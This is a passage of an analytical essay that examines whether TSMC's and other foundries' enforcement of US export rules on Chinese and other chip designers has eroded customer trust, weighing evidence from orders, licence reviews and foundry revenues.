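The best evidence would be how TSMC treats customers it can legally serve. If it refused American or European designers because of a small Chinese shareholding, or kept non-Chinese firms on hold long after it could have checked them, it would be choosing to exclude them. If it cleared them quickly, that would support the first reading. How TSMC handles licence applications would also be evidence. Reuters' sources said customers had to obtain the licences, while the Financial Times reported that the foundries were applying. A foundry is still trying to sell to its Chinese customers if it prepares their applications and argues for them, but has largely given up if it leaves each one to persuade BIS alone.

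TSMC could also object during the comment period on the rule, which runs until 19 January 2027, by asking BIS to let foundries clear small Chinese phone chips by transistor count again. Asking would be easy for the company, and the change would help its sales and its customers. Silence would be weaker evidence than a comment, because large companies often prefer to complain through trade associations or in private.

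TSMC's response to a relaxation of the US rules would better show whether the law explains its conduct. The law would explain it if BIS restored the transistor count and TSMC took its Chinese orders back, as it seems to have done after 2024, but not if TSMC kept the restrictions anyway.

The hardest test of TSMC's neutrality would be a Chinese law requiring its Nanjing plant to refuse a particular American company, backed by a credible threat to close the plant. A company that simply obeys the law wherever it operates would refuse that customer in Nanjing, just as TSMC refused Huawei in Taiwan. TSMC has never faced such a demand, so it is unclear whether it would comply.

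## Whether policing has cost foundries their customers' trust

TSMC's customers have had more than six years to react to its break with Huawei, and nearly two to react to the foundry due diligence rule. If the argument that policing undermines neutrality is right, designers will withhold information, misstate it or leave, assuming they have somewhere to go. Outsiders can't see what a designer keeps from its foundry, so most of the evidence is about which designers left, which stayed and what alternatives they had.

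### Trust and dependence

Here, trust means that a designer relies on a foundry when it could do otherwise, which outsiders can check. Orders alone don't show trust, because a designer may stay with a foundry only because nobody else can make its chip.

Let S be what it would cost the designer to move to the next-best foundry, including a new physical design, new masks, lost months and a slower chip. Let F be the extra harm the designer expects from the first foundry's policing, compared with what it would expect at the other. The designer stays as long as

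F < S.

An order therefore shows only that the designer expects less harm from staying than it would cost to move. If moving a phone processor would cost $500 million, the designer might stay while expecting $400 million of harm. If moving a simpler chip would cost $5 million and the designer still stays, it must expect less than $5 million of harm. Leaving shows that the expected harm is larger than the cost of moving, but only if the designer had a choice. When the law stops the foundry from delivering, the designer's departure reveals nothing about how much harm it expected.

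F can also include different fears. A designer may worry that the foundry will leak or report the designer's plans, or will one day have to refuse its orders. Both are failures of trust, but a government can cause the second with a ban that involves no inspection.

### Chinese designers who moved

Chinese companies that design graphics chips and AI accelerators are the most likely to have left by choice. *芯片管制收紧， 汽车智驾可能成为第一批受害者* (2026), from the Chinese business publication LatePost, reports that several of them have moved orders to Chinese foundries in recent years or have had chips made in China and abroad at the same time. An executive at one told LatePost that these companies stopped relying on luck after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls three times and set a threshold of 30 billion transistors.

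These designers began moving before November 2026, while TSMC could still lawfully make some advanced chips for Chinese customers. But the executive was describing a fear of losing supply, and didn't mention inspection or reports to Washington. The designers may also have had no choice about moving some products. A large AI accelerator usually has more than 30 billion transistors, and from January 2025 a Chinese designer couldn't get such a chip cleared without a licence.

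The sales of SMIC, China's largest foundry, also suggest that orders have been returning to China. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) reports that revenue from China rose 22 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed to orders returning from overseas, demand for AI-related chips and a faster shift to local manufacturing. Third-quarter revenue was $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China, according to Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. SMIC therefore took about $2.9 billion from Chinese customers in three months, whereas TSMC's Chinese customers spent around $10 billion in all of 2025.

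Most of this growth probably has little to do with designers leaving TSMC to avoid its inspections. The AI-related products that Zhao singled out in the third quarter were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These support an AI processor but are not accelerators, and many use older processes that the due diligence rule doesn't cover. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, writes that Chinese foundries are running full plants and making money on older processes, largely because Chinese customers buy Chinese wafers. If policing by foreign foundries were the main cause, Chinese foundries should have gained most in advanced chips, where the policing is heaviest.

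SMIC can't absorb many more advanced orders. It is China's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process, and its plants overall ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this shortage of capacity limits China's attempt to replace Nvidia more immediately than any lack of design skill.

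A low yield, or share of dies that work, makes the shortage worse. SMIC doesn't publish a figure for its advanced process. The best-known estimate is an old one from February 2025, when the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40 per cent for Huawei's latest AI processors, double that of a year earlier. A wafer with 60 large dies gives 24 good ones at a 40 per cent yield and 36 at 60 per cent, so a designer with the lower yield needs 50 per cent more wafers for the same number of chips.

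SMIC has told its customers to expect higher prices, which it calls "fairer pricing". Chinese AI chip companies pay these prices because the export controls have left them few other suppliers. Their orders are no better evidence of trust in SMIC than Nvidia's orders are of trust in TSMC.

### Chinese designers who stayed

Many Chinese designers were still using TSMC and Samsung when the November 2026 rule took effect. The carmakers NIO, Xpeng and Li Auto designed their own self-driving chips for 5-nanometre processes, and the specialist firms Horizon Robotics and Black Sesame used 7 nanometres for their main advanced products. Most of these chips were below the US performance thresholds. LatePost reports that the two foundries have paused some of this work, including chips already in packaging or testing.

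| Designer | Maker of its advanced chips | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIO | TSMC or Samsung | Has a US classification ruling and says production can continue |
| Horizon Robotics | TSMC or Samsung | Some US reviews nearly finished, others pending; some chips still shipping |
| Xiaomi | TSMC | Industry waiting to see whether its 3-nanometre chip passes review |
| Baidu's Kunlun and ByteDance | Samsung | Samsung has stopped some shipments |
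| Several designers of graphics and AI chips | Chinese foundries, sometimes alongside foreign ones | Competing for limited Chinese capacity |

Xiaomi has stayed with TSMC despite having plenty of warning. It launched its first 3-nanometre phone processor six months after TSMC halted AI work for Chinese customers in November 2024, and later launched another, the O3, for a folding phone. 快科技's *BIS收紧芯片管制！博主：已发布芯片影响不大* (2026) quotes a technology blogger who expects chips already on sale to remain in production because they passed earlier reviews. The blogger is a weak source, and LatePost's account of the wait for Xiaomi's chip suggests that the matter is not settled. In any case, no Chinese foundry offers a comparable process, so S is very large for Xiaomi and its loyalty to TSMC is weak evidence of trust.

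Samsung announced in 2019 that it would make Baidu's first Kunlun chip, so Baidu didn't go there to escape TSMC's newer checks. ByteDance looks more like a company that changed foundries, since Reuters reported in 2024 that it was developing an AI chip with Broadcom for TSMC to make. Whatever its reason, moving to Samsung did not protect it when both foundries stopped shipments in the same week. In 2024, Li's *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China* raised the possibility that Samsung and SMIC would fill the gap TSMC left. Two years later, US rules kept Samsung from filling much of it, and a lack of capacity limited SMIC.

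In the car industry, even a customer that wants to switch chips can only do so slowly. LatePost reports that carmakers usually hold four to six months of chips, while switching a car model to a different chip takes seven or eight months on average. A carmaker that started in November could therefore run short for one to four months. Its chip designer could turn to a Chinese foundry, but car customers there have to start at 12 nanometres, which is much less advanced than 5 or 7.

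Carmakers have been asking suppliers whether they could switch to Qualcomm or Nvidia chips, or to Chinese chips that already have US approval. TSMC or Samsung would probably still make the American chips, so the foundry might not lose any wafer orders even if the Chinese designer lost a customer because of the export rules.

### What Chinese designers tell Washington

More than 100 companies are now waiting for US reviews of over 300 chips, according to an industry source who spoke to LatePost. Before the new rule, only a handful of Chinese firms applied in a typical year. A designer has to give BIS technical information about a chip to get a classification ruling. These companies are disclosing more to the US government than most of them would have had to when TSMC could count their transistors.

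This counts against the claim that designers will withhold information from a foundry that polices them. A company that sends its specifications to Washington to keep its place at TSMC clearly thinks the chips are worth the exposure. It may still resent the disclosure and fear how officials will use it, but comply because it could otherwise have no product.

Some firms disclosed their designs under less pressure. One leading Chinese designer of self-driving chips applied for reviews of its two main products in July 2026, four months before it could no longer rely on the transistor count. Earlier that year, Black Sesame had announced that the US Commerce and Defense Departments had reviewed its A2000 chip. These firms may have expected tighter rules, or wanted an official ruling to show nervous carmakers. Either way, they cared more about certainty of supply than about keeping the details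 of their chips from the US government.

Chinese designers also changed their products, which the original argument didn't consider. A chip industry source told LatePost that some companies had designed chips to stay just under the 30-billion-transistor limit. Designers that did this relied honestly on a published rule, and they lost out when the November rule removed the transistor count for Chinese companies. If designers conclude that the next threshold will be just as short-lived, they will mainly lose trust in BIS. The foundry suffers too, because it can't promise customers that a chip it may lawfully make this year will still be lawful when the wafers are ready.

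So far, the Chinese evidence points much more to fear of losing supply than to fear of losing secrets. It supports part of the argument against policing, since customers who doubt a foundry's political neutrality do look for alternatives. But it gives little support to the idea that they leave because the foundry examines their designs.

### American and allied designers

American designers have kept ordering chips. NPR reported that TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was over 30 per cent higher than a year earlier and its profit almost 40 per cent higher, with the due diligence rule in force throughout the quarter. The following month, Nvidia disclosed about $50 billion of commitments to suppliers for inventory and manufacturing capacity, though not all of that was for TSMC.

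None of this proves that customers trust TSMC. During a boom in AI chips, a designer that dislikes being policed still needs wafers, and the boom would have raised TSMC's sales under almost any export rules. In the same NPR interview, chief financial officer Wendell Huang attributed customers' trust both to TSMC's policy of not designing its own chips and to its lead in technology. Customers would value that lead even if they did not trust TSMC in other respects.

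Prepayments are ambiguous evidence of trust. A customer that pays before its wafers are made is relying on the foundry to deliver them and not give the capacity to somebody else, but it may do so out of dependence as easily as confidence. TSMC took prepayments during the chip shortage of 2021, and in a shortage a designer has to pay early to get any capacity.

Second-sourcing, where a designer has two foundries make its products, is more informative because it costs money that a fully confident customer might not spend. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its next generation of AI chips in Texas, and Elon Musk later said that both Samsung and TSMC would make the generation before it. He said the aim was to have more chips than Tesla needed. Both suppliers have the same duties under US export rules, so fear of those duties would be a poor reason to add Samsung.

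Designers were also moving between the two foundries long before BIS wrote the due diligence rule. Nvidia had Samsung make its gaming chips in 2020 and returned to TSMC for the next generation in 2022. Qualcomm moved its best phone processors from Samsung to TSMC the same year. Performance, price and capacity are enough to explain such moves, so blaming a later move on policing requires evidence of the designer's reasons.

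No large American or allied designer has publicly said that it moved a chip to another foundry because the first one inspected its design or reported on it. When the US industry association complained to BIS about the rule in 2025, it focused on the rule's effect on harmless chips and on unworkable paperwork. This silence is modest evidence against a serious loss of trust. Companies rarely criticise a supplier they need, but they could have complained about the government's demands without criticising TSMC.

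The silence of the biggest designers is even less informative, because the rule requires so little of approved designers such as Nvidia and Apple. A South Korean or German start-up with authorized status would have more to complain about, since its foundry has to report on it every quarter. If policing has made friendly customers trust TSMC less, the loss should appear among companies like these, whose orders attract the least attention.

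After the November rule, DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA東協出口陷不確定性 ASIC陣營目光鎖定「台積產能」* (2026) reported that designers of custom AI chips, including America's Broadcom and Taiwan's MediaTek, were interested in more of TSMC's capacity now that Nvidia's sales to South-East Asia were uncertain. These designers have few other good options, so they might want more wafers from TSMC even if they distrusted it. Their interest mainly shows that TSMC can replace a lost order quickly.

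### Designers in third countries and new firms

A start-up in Singapore or Brazil, which can no longer rely on the transistor count, gets much more of the policing than Nvidia does and has much less bargaining power. In November TSMC held some non-Chinese developers' shipments for checks, according to Nikkei Asia. Faisal and InternetUA's *Компанія TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026) both relay that report, so they don't confirm it independently. Neither gives the developers' names, number or countries, or the length of the delays. If some were in Germany or California, they would have learned that a rule aimed at other companies can delay their chips too.

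Getting a licence can take much longer than a week. LatePost cites an April 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which more than half of the technology companies that responded said export licences took over six months on average. About a third reported waits of more than 300 days. The survey covered exporters of many kinds, and several respondents said that applications involving China tended to stall at the last stage, so a Singaporean designer might wait less. BIS has also lost nearly a fifth of its staff since 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that LatePost cites, and now has over 300 Chinese chips to consider.

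Take a start-up with 60 engineers who cost $150,000 each per year, figures chosen only for illustration. Its engineers cost $9 million a year, so a wait of 300 days costs

$9 million × 300 / 365 ≈ $7.4 million

in salaries alone, before it has sold a chip. A large company could put the engineers on another product while it waited. A start-up with one product might run out of money, and its investors will know that before they decide whether to fund it.

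Other companies' attempts to look less Chinese also hurt designers in Singapore. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese technology and chip companies that set up a legal entity in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia. Many have ordinary commercial reasons, such as avoiding tariffs. But as more Chinese companies acquire Singapore addresses, having one becomes less reassuring to a foundry, even when a start-up has no Chinese owner.

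It is too early to say how these designers have responded. The rule has applied to them for less than three weeks, and a new chip takes years to plan and design, so even a firm that decided in November to avoid TSMC would not yet have moved a product. Their first visible response might be to choose a 28-nanometre process for a new chip, or to put their headquarters in a country where designers can still rely on the transistor count. A founder who incorporated in Munich instead of Singapore for this reason would still be a TSMC customer, so the effect of policing would not appear in any foundry's sales figures.

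Outside packaging houses may notice sooner. Six of the 24 that BIS approved to count transistors are South Korean, as 이 reports, and they can no longer clear chips for designers in the affected countries. A designer that moves its packaging elsewhere for that reason hasn't lost trust in the packaging house, whose count is as accurate as it was before November.

### Whether uniform rules protect a foundry's standing

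Defenders of the export rules can grant that customers dislike being policed and still deny that any foundry has lost business as a result. Suppose a designer values TSMC's service at a and Samsung's at b, net of the price of the wafers. It chooses TSMC if a is greater than b. If a new rule imposes the same burden r on customers of both foundries, the designer compares a − r with b − r, and r cancels out. The designer is worse off, but the rule gives it no reason to switch foundries.

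This is correct, and it explains why Chinese customers didn't switch between TSMC and Samsung after the halts at both in the same week. But it shows only that foundries keep their standing relative to each other. Customers could trust every foundry less and still divide their orders in the same proportions.

The burden also differs slightly between foundries. The transistor count favours foundries that do their own packaging, such as TSMC and Samsung, over smaller ones that outsource it. Foundries can choose how to apply the rules, too. If TSMC took two months to check a Californian designer's ownership and Samsung took two days, the burdens would no longer cancel out.

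A customer can avoid r entirely by not ordering an advanced chip, for example by buying a finished one from Qualcomm. It could also go to a foundry that US rules don't reach in practice, most obviously SMIC. The US claims authority over SMIC's chips too, but it has had the company on the Entity List since 2020 and has already denied it much of the equipment it wants. BIS therefore has less left to threaten SMIC with, and American officials can't easily inspect its plants.

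SMIC has been growing faster than Samsung, the policed foundry just ahead of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC had 5.4 per cent of global foundry revenue and Samsung had 5.9 per cent, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). SMIC's revenue had risen 20 per cent in three months, while the combined revenue of the top ten foundries had risen 11.5 per cent. A critic of the rules might take this as a sign that customers prefer a foundry that doesn't report to Washington.

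The customers' nationalities suggest otherwise. If designers everywhere were looking for a foundry beyond American reach, SMIC's foreign sales should be rising. Based on Ma's figures, SMIC had about $290 million in sales to customers outside China in the third quarter, roughly the same as in the second. Nearly all its growth came from Chinese companies, which are pushed towards SMIC by export controls and political encouragement at home. American customers still provided 7.8 per cent of its revenue, or about $250 million, so some are willing to use a Chinese foundry.

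Even this comparison is imperfect, because some foreign designers may have wanted SMIC's wafers and failed to get them. SMIC had little spare capacity, and Zhao said it had adjusted its allocation because Chinese demand was growing faster than demand elsewhere. SMIC also can't make the most advanced chips, so its foreign sales can't be used to predict what Nvidia or Apple would do if an unpoliced foundry could make chips as advanced as TSMC's.

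SMIC is not neutral either. Chinese state investors own a large part of it, so a designer in Munich that fears American officials will see its order quantities has at least as much reason to worry about Chinese officials. Every foundry that offers leading-edge manufacturing today is exposed to pressure from Washington or Beijing, so designers have had no chance to show whether they would choose one that was not.

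### Whether vetting can increase trust

Some customers may trust a foundry more because it checks the others. Vetting makes it less likely that BIS will cut off the American parts and service that all TSMC's customers depend on. A cutoff would be far more serious than the possible $1 billion penalty in the Sophgo case, which is less than 1 per cent of TSMC's revenue for 2025. Honest designers also competed with Sophgo for scarce wafers, so TSMC would have had more to sell them if it had caught Sophgo sooner.

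Approved designers have a more direct interest in the foundry's checks. Some Chinese companies worked with approved foreign designers to get their chips through the rules, and LatePost's sources expect BIS to review such joint projects too. An approved designer that vouches for a partner's chip could lose its status if the chip ends up with Huawei. It might well welcome the foundry's own questions about where the chips were going, even though they would slow the order.

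Market commentators have made a version of this claim for some time. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Halt 7nm and Below Chip Shipments* (2024) suggested that complying with US rules could bring TSMC more American business in the long run, despite the loss of Chinese orders. After the November 2026 rule, Taiwanese analysts in 三立新聞網's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看* expected a limited effect on Taiwan's chip industry and also regarded compliance as an advantage for TSMC and the packaging company ASE.

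These are forecasts about competitiveness, and neither cites a customer who chose TSMC because of its vetting. American orders did grow after the 2024 halt, but the AI boom explains that growth, so it doesn't show that vetting attracted customers or that policing did no harm. Investors may also like compliance because it lowers the risk to TSMC's shares, whether or not it reassures phone-chip designers.

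The Sophgo affair gave TSMC's customers reason for alarm if they cared a great deal about a foundry's vetting. In October 2024, the press reported that a die made by TSMC had turned up in a Huawei AI processor, and in 2025 estimates of the number of such dies ran into the millions. No major customer is known to have left. Customers may have thought the failure forgivable, or not cared much who else TSMC supplied, but most couldn't have taken their most advanced chips elsewhere, so their staying is weak evidence of how much they cared about vetting.

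A customer that chose the stricter of two equally capable foundries, or paid extra for its checks, would be much better evidence, but none is publicly known to have done so. Customers would also have trouble telling which foundry was stricter, because TSMC and Samsung follow the same rules and neither publishes how many orders it has turned away.
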